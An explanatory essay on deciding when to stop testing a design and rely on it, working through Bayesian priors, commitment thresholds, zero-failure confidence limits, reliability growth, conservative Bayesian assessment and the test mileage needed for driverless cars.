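# When to Stop Testing a Design and Rely on It

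## The decision to stop testing and rely on a design

Testing a design means running it, or a prototype of it, under known conditions and recording whether it fails. Makers of kettles, aircraft and software do this before other people depend on their products. They eventually stop because every test takes time and money, and no amount of testing guarantees a faultless design. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *How much testing is enough?* (2016) treats stopping as an economic decision, in which a system should be delivered when its benefits, even with the remaining errors, outweigh the risks, or when finding the next defect would cost more than it saves. Reliability engineers and statisticians have worked out how much a set of test results can establish, and decision theorists have worked out how to act on the uncertainty that remains.

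### Four options

Someone with a tested design can commit to it, test it further, redesign it in the hope of removing a fault, or abandon it. Committing means stopping the tests and entrusting resources, people or the public to the design. The other three options keep it out of use, at least for now, so a first analysis can group them together as holding back.

They differ considerably in cost, though. Redesign costs more than it appears to, because the old test results apply only to the old design. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only a long run without failure afterwards gives confidence that it did not. Continuing a test that is going badly also has a cost. Brown and Rutemiller give a rule for a planned series of n trials. Stopping after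 k trials to redesign adds k trials to the total, since the new version needs all n and stopping early saves the remaining n − k. Under their rule, the maker should start the redesign at once if the expected cost of continuing is at least as high as that of abandoning the test.

### Failure probability, operational profile, prior and posterior

Take an electric kettle with a switch that cuts the power when the water boils. The switch's failure probability is the chance that it fails on one use. (For a device that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shut-down system, engineers count failures per demand instead.) Suppose a sound design fails once in 10,000 boils and a bad one once in 100.

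People boil different amounts of water in a kettle, sometimes leave the lid open and let limescale build up. The operational profile is the mix of these conditions and how often each occurs, and a failure probability means little without one. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, where a program's reliability depends on its environment and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

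The prior is the probability the maker gives to the switch being sound before seeing the test results. If 17 of the maker's last 20 new switch designs turned out sound, a reasonable prior is 0.85. The maker then boils the kettle 50 times, in conditions that match real kitchens, and the switch works every time. A sound switch gets through such a run 99.5% of the time and a bad one 60.5% of the time. Multiplying each figure by its prior gives 0.85 × 0.995 = 0.846 for "sound and passed" and 0.15 × 0.605 = 0.091 for "bad and passed". The first is about 90% of the total, so the posterior, the probability of soundness after the results, is 0.90, a smaller rise than most people would guess. This posterior becomes the prior for the next test.

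### Two errors

The maker can commit to a bad design or hold back a good one. How often each error happens depends on the stopping rule, the rule that turns the results so far into a decision to accept, reject or go on. Here are three such rules applied to the two kinds of switch:

| Rule for accepting the switch | Chance of accepting a bad one | Chance of rejecting a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in 50 boils | 60.5% | 0.5% |
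| No failure in 500 boils | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| At most one failure in 1,000 boils | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Raising the test from 50 boils to 500 while still allowing no failures makes a bad switch less likely to pass, but it makes a sound one more likely to be rejected, since even a sound switch has more chances to fail. Allowing one failure in 1,000 boils keeps both risks low, but takes twenty times as many boils as the first rule. Neither risk reaches zero, however long the test, because a switch can always do better or worse than usual by chance. A maker who rejects every switch will never sell a bad one, but will hold back every good one. A long test of a sound design also delays a useful product.

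The table also overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that the maker knows what a failure looks like and how often a bad switch fails. The maker of a more complicated product may not know either. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, observe that a developer could watch an AI system in real use for an arbitrarily long time and still not see every type of failure. Their procedure instead certifies, at a stated level of confidence, that the chance of the next task producing a new type of failure has fallen below a limit. The developer has to choose both the limit and the confidence level, because statistics can't determine what they should be.

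### The commitment threshold

How certain we should be before relying on a design depends on the stakes. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner compared two claims that an inspector might accept based on a sample: that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The claim about the drug requires much more certainty because a mistake would be much more serious.

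The kettle maker can put numbers on this. After the 50 boils, the design is sound with probability 0.9. Committing gains 100 if it is sound and loses 500 if it is not (recalls, damages, burnt worktops), in thousands of pounds or any other unit. Holding back gives 0. On average, then, committing is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 90 − 50 = 40,

and the maker should commit. The two terms are also the prices of the two errors. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, a paper on comparing versions of an online product, describe a stopping rule with one cost for a false positive, another for a false negative and a small charge for every observation. Here the false positive (committing to a bad switch) costs 500 and the false negative (forgoing a good one) costs 100. Holding back therefore carries an expected cost of 90, and committing one of 50.

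To find where the balance tips, write q for the probability that the design is bad, G for the gain and L for the loss. Committing beats holding back when

(1 − q) × G − q × L > 0, that is, when q < G / (G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 500, the threshold is 100/600, or 1/6. The maker's q is 0.1, which is below the threshold. If q were 0.2, the maker would lose 20 on average by committing.

The same rule has existed in medicine for decades, though doctors have not used it widely. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version derived from earlier work by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If we replace "disease" with "sound design" and set B = 100 and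 H = 500, the threshold is 5/6, so we should commit to a design when it is at least that likely to be sound.

As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls:

| Loss if the design is bad | Commit only if the chance of a bad design is below | Average value of committing at a 0.1 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/2 (50%) | 80 |
| 500 | 1/6 (16.7%) | 40 |
| 900 | 1/10 (10%) | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1/51 (2.0%) | −410 |
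| 50,000 | 1/501 (0.2%) | −4,910 |

The switch and its test record are the same in every row. The record is enough to justify selling the kettle when a mistake costs 500, but far from enough when a mistake costs 5,000. Once the loss is much larger than the gain, making the loss ten times larger cuts the tolerable chance of a bad design to about a tenth.

*Determining how much software assurance is enough?* (2005) concedes that the probabilities and sizes of loss are hard to quantify. But a rough estimate may be enough, because the maker needs to know only that the loss is under 900, not that it is 500.

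- The gain and the loss are differences from what happens if the design stays out of use, and that is not always harmless. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery: human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk.
- The probability and the loss must not both contain the same chance, a mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues call double counting. A maker who takes q as the chance of a fire, and then also scales the loss down by the chance of a fire, will set the threshold far too high.
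- The rule compares committing with holding back when no further test is on offer. For the case where one is, Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), set two thresholds, with testing as the best choice between them. So the kettle maker might still do better to test again before committing, depending on what the test costs and how much it could reveal.

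Committing carries risk even when it is the correct decision, and the kettle maker still loses 500 one time in ten. Premature trust means committing on evidence too weak for what is at stake, whether or not the design then works.

A test laboratory can report a probability of 0.1 and leave the comparison with the threshold of 1/6 to whoever will bear the loss. Rudner considered the objection that a scientist need only report the probability and can leave acceptance to others, and he answered that reporting a probability already means accepting a claim about it. For engineering purposes, the objection is stronger than his answer. Still, the separation is never perfect, because a laboratory is already weighing one error against the other when it decides whether a switch that cut out three seconds late has "failed".

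### The rules people use instead

Testers often stop by simpler rules. Michael Bolton, a software tester, lists eleven of them on DevelopSense and gives at least one reason to doubt each. Several have nothing to do with whether the design is ready to rely on. Under his "Dead Horse" rule, for instance, testers stop because the program has so many bugs that coming changes will invalidate any further results, and the natural next step is redesign.

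According to Bolton, the most common rule for many testers is to stop when time runs out. Stopping when the budget runs out is similar. Neither rule depends on the quality of the design, since the deadline is the same for a sound switch and a bad one. An empty budget rules out testing more, but it does not make committing the best of the other three options. If the chance of a bad design is 0.2, the kettle maker should hold back whether or not it has money left for testing.

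Another custom is to ship when all the planned tests pass. This at least uses the results, but it doesn't account for how easily a bad design could have passed, how closely the tests resemble the operational profile, or how much harm a mistake would do. The plan may consist of only fifty boils, which a bad switch survives three times in five. Bolton adds that testing may raise important questions that nobody had thought of when writing the plan.

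The most persuasive custom is to stop when bugs have become rare. Rarity is real evidence, provided that the testers are still looking: one reader of Bolton's list describes people who go on running tests whose results they already know, so that they have in effect stopped testing without anyone noticing. But how rare is rare enough? *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) works through a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988, using a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. Finding a bug before release instead of after it saves a fifth of what a day of testing costs. The rule says to stop on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 still in the program. Testers are then still finding about five bugs a day, which is exactly enough to pay for the day. If each early find saved the cost of a whole day, they should continue until they were finding about one a day, with some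 52 left. The bugs behave identically in both cases, and only the costs differ. (The model also assumes that repairs never create new bugs, which its expositor admits is unrealistic.)

*AdaStop* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop checking test results from a neural network, includes both kinds of rule. One is to stop after a set number of fault-free results in a row, which is simple and needs no cost estimates. The default is to stop when the estimated chance that the next check will reveal a fault drops below the cost of the check divided by the value of finding a fault. Bolton's "No more interesting questions" rule, under which testers stop when no remaining answer is worth the cost of getting it, is much like the default rule but stated in words. These rules cover only whether to keep testing, and a design can still be too likely to be bad to sell when more tests are not worth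 running.

### Reliable, and shown to be reliable

A switch can be sound without anyone having good grounds to believe it. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish achieving a reliability goal from validating it, which means gaining justified confidence that the design has met it. They argue that even if the best design practice did achieve the very low failure rates required of software whose failure could kill people, "we would not know of our achievement" before a great deal of operational use. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the kettle. After 50 boils, a switch that fails once in 10,000 uses and one that fails once in 100 will usually have identical records, and the maker has to decide from those records.

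Most of the risk in relying on a design can come from the chance that the safety claim made for it is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of a passenger on a newly certified airliner. Suppose, for illustration, that nine new models in ten have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, and that the tenth, though properly certified, has a probability of one in a hundred. A passenger who knows nothing more about the model accepts a risk of about one in a thousand, ten thousand times the certified figure, even though the aircraft is very probably as safe as its makers claim. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that this model is the tenth, and it falls as the model accumulates closely monitored flights without surprises.

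## How much passed tests prove, and what a failure changes

The kettle maker could work out how often a bad switch survives 50 boils only because we assumed that bad switches fail once in 100 boils. Makers rarely know the failure rate. More often, they have a run of tests with no failures and want to know how high the failure probability could still be.

### A run without failures

Let p be the failure probability, so that the switch works on one boil with probability 1 − p. If one boil has no effect on the next, the switch works twice running with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n times running with probability

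(1 − p)^n.

The chance that a bad switch passes 50 boils is 0.99^50, the 60.5% in the earlier table. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, concede that this is an idealisation, but find it reasonable for a reactor's shut-down system, where demands come far apart in time. If the same conditions carry over from one test to the next, n tests prove less than the formula implies.

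To turn a clean record into a limit on p, we can ask which values of p would make that record unlikely. Suppose "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The limit is then the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons reading reports of more than 30 patients with no complications. The rule gives 6% at n = 50, where the exact figure is 5.8%, and 30% at n = 10, where the exact figure is 26%.

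Fifty boils without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above about 6%. Ruling out a switch that fails once in 100 boils would take about 300 boils without a failure. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in beds without cardiac monitoring and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

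It is a mistake to use the 3/n limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, explains that regulators want companies to use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that turned up only after a drug went on sale. It warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. For example, if a company tried its drug on 300 people and none of them had a particular reaction, that reaction is listed as affecting up to 1 in 100 people, even if the true figure is one in a million.

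For 99% confidence we replace 0.05 with 0.01, whose logarithm is −4.605, and the rule of three becomes a rule of 4.6. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accordingly gives about 4,600 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. The exact numbers are these:

| Failure probability to rule out | Passes needed, 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
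|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising the reliability target lengthens a test much more than raising the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence a little more than doubles the test, while demonstrating a failure probability ten times lower makes it ten times longer. The same holds for systems that run continuously. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours requires about 46,000 hours of failure-free testing. Failure probabilities far below 1 in 10,000 soon become impractical to demonstrate by testing.

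A test of 46,000 demands is long but possible. Littlewood reports that engineers ran one on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Earlier, the software's assessors had judged their evidence too weak to support the original target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. They settled for 1 in 1,000, and a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case showed that this was enough.

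### From a limit to a forecast

A confidence level of 99% describes the method: if p were at or above the limit, a run this clean would happen at most 1% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular switch is good. For that we need a prior, and Littlewood and Wright use the uniform one, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n passes and no failures, the probability that p is below some limit p₀ is then

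1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1).

This formula differs from the earlier one only by the extra 1 in the exponent. A uniform prior therefore has the same effect as one more passed test, so the number of demands needed falls from 4,603 to 4,602.

The two methods agree so closely because a uniform prior contains very little information. It is also more pessimistic than it sounds, since it gives even odds that the device fails more often than it works. The kettle maker, who starts with an 85% chance that the switch is sound and knows how often a faulty one fails, needs 288 clean boils to be 99% sure the switch is sound. Someone with a uniform prior needs 458 to be 99% sure only that the switch fails less than once in 100 boils.

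Owners usually want to know whether the thing will work for the next year, and they can't learn that from a limit on p, whichever prior we use. Littlewood and Wright think that people who hear "99% sure that p is below 1 in 1,000" treat p as if it were 1 in 1,000, and they call this dangerously misleading. There is still a 1% chance that p is higher, and it could be as high as 1, which means certain failure. In that worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the supposed limit.

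A forecast avoids this by averaging over everything that p might be. Take a system that runs continuously and fails at an unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it survives t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose that beforehand every rate, however large, is equally likely. After t hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the density t × e^(−λt), which favours low rates more strongly as t grows. To find the chance of surviving another s hours, we average e^(−λs) over that density:

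∫ e^(−λs) × t × e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s), with λ running from 0 to infinity.

If s equals t, the probability is one half. By this calculation, a machine that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year. For a 99% chance of getting through the next year, it must first run for 99 years without failing.

This result depends heavily on its prior, which is spread evenly over all rates up to infinity. Such a prior does not add up to 1 (statisticians call it improper), so nobody can literally hold it as a belief. Littlewood and Wright like that the answer depends only on the ratio of s to t, so it is the same in hours or in minutes. But other priors are also meant to represent ignorance. One, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, weights each rate λ by 1/√λ and gives 71% instead of one half. The kettle maker's prior gives a 96% chance that a switch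 that has worked for 50 boils will work for 50 more. The one half is best read as the forecast for someone who knows only the test record.

### When a test fails

Suppose the kettle switch works 50 times and fails on the 51st boil. A bad switch is a hundred times as likely as a sound one to fail on any given boil, so the failure divides the odds that the switch is sound by 100, and the probability that it is sound drops from 90% to 8.5%. Each later success raises the odds by only 1%. If the maker changes nothing, the switch needs about 400 more boils without a failure to bring that probability back to 5/6, the point at which committing becomes worthwhile.

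Most makers would repair the switch, and then it is less obvious what to do with the old record. Littlewood and Wright faced this question with the protection software of a nuclear reactor. The utility had offered to show that the software could handle 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. If one occurred, the regulator would insist that the utility find and remove the fault. The repaired software would then restart the test, with no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

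Restarting the test after a repair is less strict than it looks, because it discards the evidence from the failure along with the earlier passes. An early failure may mean that the developers worked badly or that the design is too complicated, and repairing one fault fixes neither problem. Restarting also gives a poor design unlimited attempts to pass. If the kettle maker restarts after each failure and the repairs achieve nothing, a bad switch has a 94% chance of passing the 50-boil test within three attempts.

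Littlewood and Wright keep the whole record instead. They assume that a repair leaves the failure probability where it was, neither better nor worse, so the failures and passes from before and after it can go into one posterior. The tester then looks up how many demands the software must have handled in total, given the number of failures so far. The answer depends on which claim the tester wants to make:

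| Failures so far | Total demands needed to be 99% sure that p is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands needed for a 99% chance that the next 46 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

The forecast covers 46 demands so that both columns start at the same number. Once failures occur, the forecast is much more demanding, because the expected number of failures in the next 46 demands is roughly 46 × (failures + 1) / (total demands). Keeping this at about 0.01 requires twice the original total after one failure and three times after two. The limit on p rises more slowly because more failures raise the estimate of p but also make it proportionally more precise, so the limit can be proportionally closer to the average.

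Under the rule in the first column, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the one the software has just failed. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the software must handle another 5,635 demands without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it comes on demand 4,602, just before the end, the software needs only another 2,033. This never happens with the forecast, which requires 4,627 more successes even after a failure on demand 4,602. Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast partly for that reason, but mainly because it answers the owner's question.

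Only the totals matter, not the order of the results. That helped with the reactor, where it was convenient to run the simulated demands in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. But the tester can't stop at a failure in the first batch, because in a properly random order it might have come much later. The tester has to run the whole planned set and then count the failures. Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, a design that keeps failing may never be accepted, so testing could go on indefinitely. If testers instead restart the test after each failure, almost any design will eventually pass.

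### Why the last repair is a risk

The assumption that repairs change nothing is too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another. It is too pessimistic because a successful repair must improve the software at least slightly. Littlewood and Wright defend ignoring this improvement because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure probability, and it may have been almost nothing.

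When a programmer tries to repair a fault, introducing a new one is more worrying than failing to remove the old one, because there is no limit to how bad the new fault could be. The software had at least handled some number of demands before the old fault caused a failure, but there is no such evidence about the new fault. Rerunning the failed test will usually reveal the old fault if it remains, but that test wasn't designed to find the new one.

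Littlewood considers using the share of earlier repairs that went wrong to estimate the chance that the latest one did. Even if that share were one in twenty, which would be a good record, the tester could be only 95% sure of the latest repair. Software that protects a reactor needs more confidence than that, and only a long run without failures after the repair can provide it.

Littlewood's cautious advice is therefore to treat repaired software as new and count only the failure-free run since the last repair. This resembles the restart that he and Wright had criticised three years earlier, but the two arguments are compatible, because a repair can make the earlier passes worthless as evidence while the earlier failure still counts against the developers and the design. A tester who accepts both arguments could drop the passes and keep the failure, as if it had come on the first demand.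 By Littlewood and Wright's figures, the repaired software would then have to handle 6,634 demands without failure to satisfy the limit, or 9,228 to satisfy the forecast.

### Reliability growth and its diminishing returns

For less critical products, makers often accept the risk in each repair and rely on the trend. They test, repair what fails and test again, and the failures usually come further and further apart. Engineers call this reliability growth, and they fit statistical models to the times between failures to estimate how reliable the product is now and how it will improve. Littlewood gives the results for a command and control system, with times in seconds of running:

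| Failures found and repaired | Total test time | Estimated mean time to the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total test time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Each extra second of mean time to failure required 43 seconds of testing between the 40th and 50th failures, and 113 seconds between the 120th and 130th. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood says every data set analysed at his research centre showed the same pattern.

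Faults that often cause failures tend to show up first, so testers remove them first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so testers wait longer to find each one and gain less by removing it. Together, the longer waits and smaller gains slow the improvement from further testing.

Some faults can cause problems far more often than others. In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM published estimates for nine large software products, which Littlewood reproduces. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long each would take, on average, to cause a problem. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where a fault would cause a problem about once in 5,000 years of use. Faults in the most frequent class, which would each cause a problem about every 19 months, made up roughly 1% of the total or less.

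A class's share of the problems is proportional to the number of faults in it multiplied by how often each one shows up. In the first product on Adams's list, the faults that showed up most often were 0.7% of the total and would cause about 42% of the problems. The faults that showed up least often were 34% of the total but would cause less than 1% of the problems, so users would not notice if a team removed them all.

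So the number of faults found or remaining is a poor guide to reliability. Late repairs also stop being worth the risk, because each one removes a fault that users would almost never have met and may add one that they meet every week.

Growth models extrapolate, too, so their forecasts are right only if the trend continues. A new feature or a change in the debugging team can break the trend. No single model is accurate for every product, so according to Littlewood, engineers run several on the same failure data and learn which has been predicting well. That works for modest reliability goals. In another of his examples, a system in real use had settled at about one failure per 100 hours after several hundred failures, and nobody could tell from the curve whether the rate would eventually approach zero or level off as new faults replaced the old ones.

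### Using only the beliefs one can defend

A full prior gives a probability to every possible value of p, and few people could justify all those numbers to a regulator. The uniform prior avoids that work but doesn't represent what anyone knows. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe a third option, conservative Bayesian inference, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the result from the one that is worst for the claim.

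Suppose the kettle's maker can defend only one belief, that with probability 0.85 the switch fails at most once in 10,000 boils. The other 15% could cover any higher failure rate. After 50 clean boils, the chance that the next 50 will also be clean is then at least 95.5%. The chance is lowest if a bad switch fails about once in 68 boils, which is often enough to fail soon but rarely enough to have passed the first 50. A switch that fails on every boil could not have passed, and one that fails once in 9,000 boils would probably get through the next 50 as well. The maker's original assumption about bad switches gave 95.7%, so dropping it lowers the figure by only 0.2 percentage points in this case.

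The worst prior changes with the claim. If the maker wants to claim that the switch is sound, the worst possibility is that bad switches fail only slightly more often than once in 10,000 boils. No test can tell such a switch from a sound one, so the probability of soundness stays at 0.85 however many boils succeed. If the maker used this second prior to forecast the next 50 boils, it would give a 99.5% chance that all of them succeed, well above the true worst case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that using a prior that is cautious for one claim to support another leads to unjustified optimism.

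Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst forecast for any mixture of passes and failures. They compare it with Littlewood and Wright's rule by keeping just three facts from the uniform prior: how much probability it puts below 1 in a million, how much between there and 1 in 10,000, and how much above. For a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed, they find:

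| Failures so far | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 5.5 |

With no failures, the worst prior requires about ten times as much testing as the uniform prior, and with one or two failures it requires between five and six times as much. These ratios depend on the starting beliefs. The uniform prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, and an assessor with solid evidence of good workmanship could justify a much more favourable prior.

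A failure can also do permanent damage to the case for relying on a switch. The maker's one defensible belief was that p is at most 1 in 10,000 with probability 0.85, which allows all of that 0.85 to be on a perfect switch, with p = 0. If the switch fails once, it can't be perfect, so only the other 15% is left, and the maker's belief allows those switches to fail almost every time. The worst-case chance of any future success is therefore zero, and stays there however many boils succeed afterwards.

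To avoid this, the assessor needs to give some probability to a band in which the design is very reliable but not perfect, with both a lower and an upper edge. This may still not be enough, because after a failure, endless success can at best persuade a cautious assessor that p is at the top edge of the band. The assessor's stated belief gives no grounds for a lower value. In Salako and Muhammad's example, if the top edge is above about 1 in 4,600, a p at that edge is too high to support the claim of a 99% chance of 46 successes, so after one failure the assessor can never accept that claim.

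A failure takes the most confidence from an assessor who had hoped that the software contained no faults. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor starts with a probability of 0.9 that this is so. As tests continue without failure, the chance of a long future run without failures rises towards certainty. A single failure shows that the software has a fault, so the 0.9 no longer applies. The chance can then rise to at most 90.5% if the top edge is 1 in 100,000, and to at most 0.0045% if it is 1 in 1,000.

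Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to object that a zero chance of working next time is too cautious for a program that has failed once and then worked a million times. They reply that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow, and that a result of zero shows which unfavourable possibilities the evidence has not ruled out.

The reply is logically sound, and it suits a regulator, who needs to know what the applicant has not yet justified. It is less useful to the kettle maker, because nobody who has seen a switch fail once and then work ten thousand times believes that it will almost certainly fail on the next boil. A maker who gets that answer has left out some beliefs and should add them before deciding.

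Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue against this kind of caution in general. They think it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can later lead to bad decisions. Suppose the kettle has had 50 clean boils, but the gain is now 100 and the loss 600. The candid estimate of the chance of a bad switch is 0.1, so committing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30. The cautious estimate is 0.15, which makes committing worth −5, so the maker holds back a product that was worth selling. The loss of 600 already accounts for the harm a bad switch does, so raising the probability out of caution counts that harm twice.

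The maker can get something from both approaches by calculating the best case as well as the worst, which statisticians call robust Bayesian inference. With the one defensible belief and 50 clean boils, the chance that the next 50 succeed is between 95.5% and 100%. If the maker needs 90%, every prior that fits the belief leads to the same decision, so there is no point arguing about priors. If the maker needs 98%, the decision depends on how bad the bad switches are, and taking a few old ones apart might settle that sooner than more boiling.

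## Reliability targets that testing cannot reach

Engineers could test the Sizewell reactor software on 46,000 demands, but some designs have targets thousands of times stricter. Software that controls an aircraft in flight may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to check such a target and concluded that no practical amount of testing would be enough.

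### Waiting for one failure

Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If failures come at a constant rate, with a mean time to failure of μ hours, the chance of one within 10 hours is 1 − e^(−10/μ), which for large μ is almost exactly 10/μ. Setting this equal to one in a billion gives

μ = 10 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 billion hours.

Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion:

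| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, the testers would have seen only one failure, which gives a very rough estimate of the rate. A failure-free run would have to be about three times as long to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that makers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

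### Extrapolating from debugging

Projecting the trend in reliability growth might require less testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program called A1, from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line fits the logarithms of the six probabilities fairly well, and its slope implies that each repair cut the failure probability to about a quarter of what it was.

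The projection then goes as follows:

1. A program that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in a 10-hour mission. To meet the target, it can fail at most once in 360 trillion inputs.
2. On the fitted line, the program gets there once programmers have removed 23 bugs.
3. They can't remove the 23rd bug until they have found it, and by then it causes a failure only about once in 107 trillion inputs.
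4. At ten inputs a second, they should expect to wait 340,000 years for it.

For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trend continues perfectly. A1's last measured failure probability was about 275 billion times the target, and nobody knows whether the trend line stays straight over that distance. Even if it does, a growth model only saves testers from testing the final version. They still have to find the last few bugs, which are almost as rare as the failures they want to rule out.

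### Systems that act rarely

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The expected test time is the time one test takes, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the allowed failure probability. A system that receives few inputs therefore needs far less testing, provided that each test is quick. With the same target and a tenth of a second per test, they get:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
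|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They think this is less promising than it looks. Flight-control software has to read its sensors ten or more times a second, and testers cannot change that rate. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. The tester must also check whether each answer was right.

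The exception matters more for protection systems, which may wait months for a demand. Computers have also become much faster. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test rig at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core and, within that time, checked each answer against a formal specification. At that rate, a 32-core machine needs less than a day to try every possible input to a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags, about 134 million combinations. After trying them all, the tester has no failure probability left to estimate, but may still doubt whether the specification is correct and whether the test computer behaves like the real one.

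### Counting miles

Nobody can try every input to a self-driving car. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the distances are:

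| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. (The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. At 5 billion miles, the chance of missing it is one half.)

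*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this type rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derive without the normal distribution. It hardly affects the 11 billion miles, since a fleet would see about 100 deaths over that distance. It does matter for cars that are much safer than human drivers, which would have few deaths to count but would also need far fewer miles to show a difference.

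Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone, so a million miles of driving (a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each) might be enough to show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers. This is sensible if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier, on average, than a human driver's, but in 2016 nobody had the data to check.

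### What Waymo's record can support

There is now much more data, mostly from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

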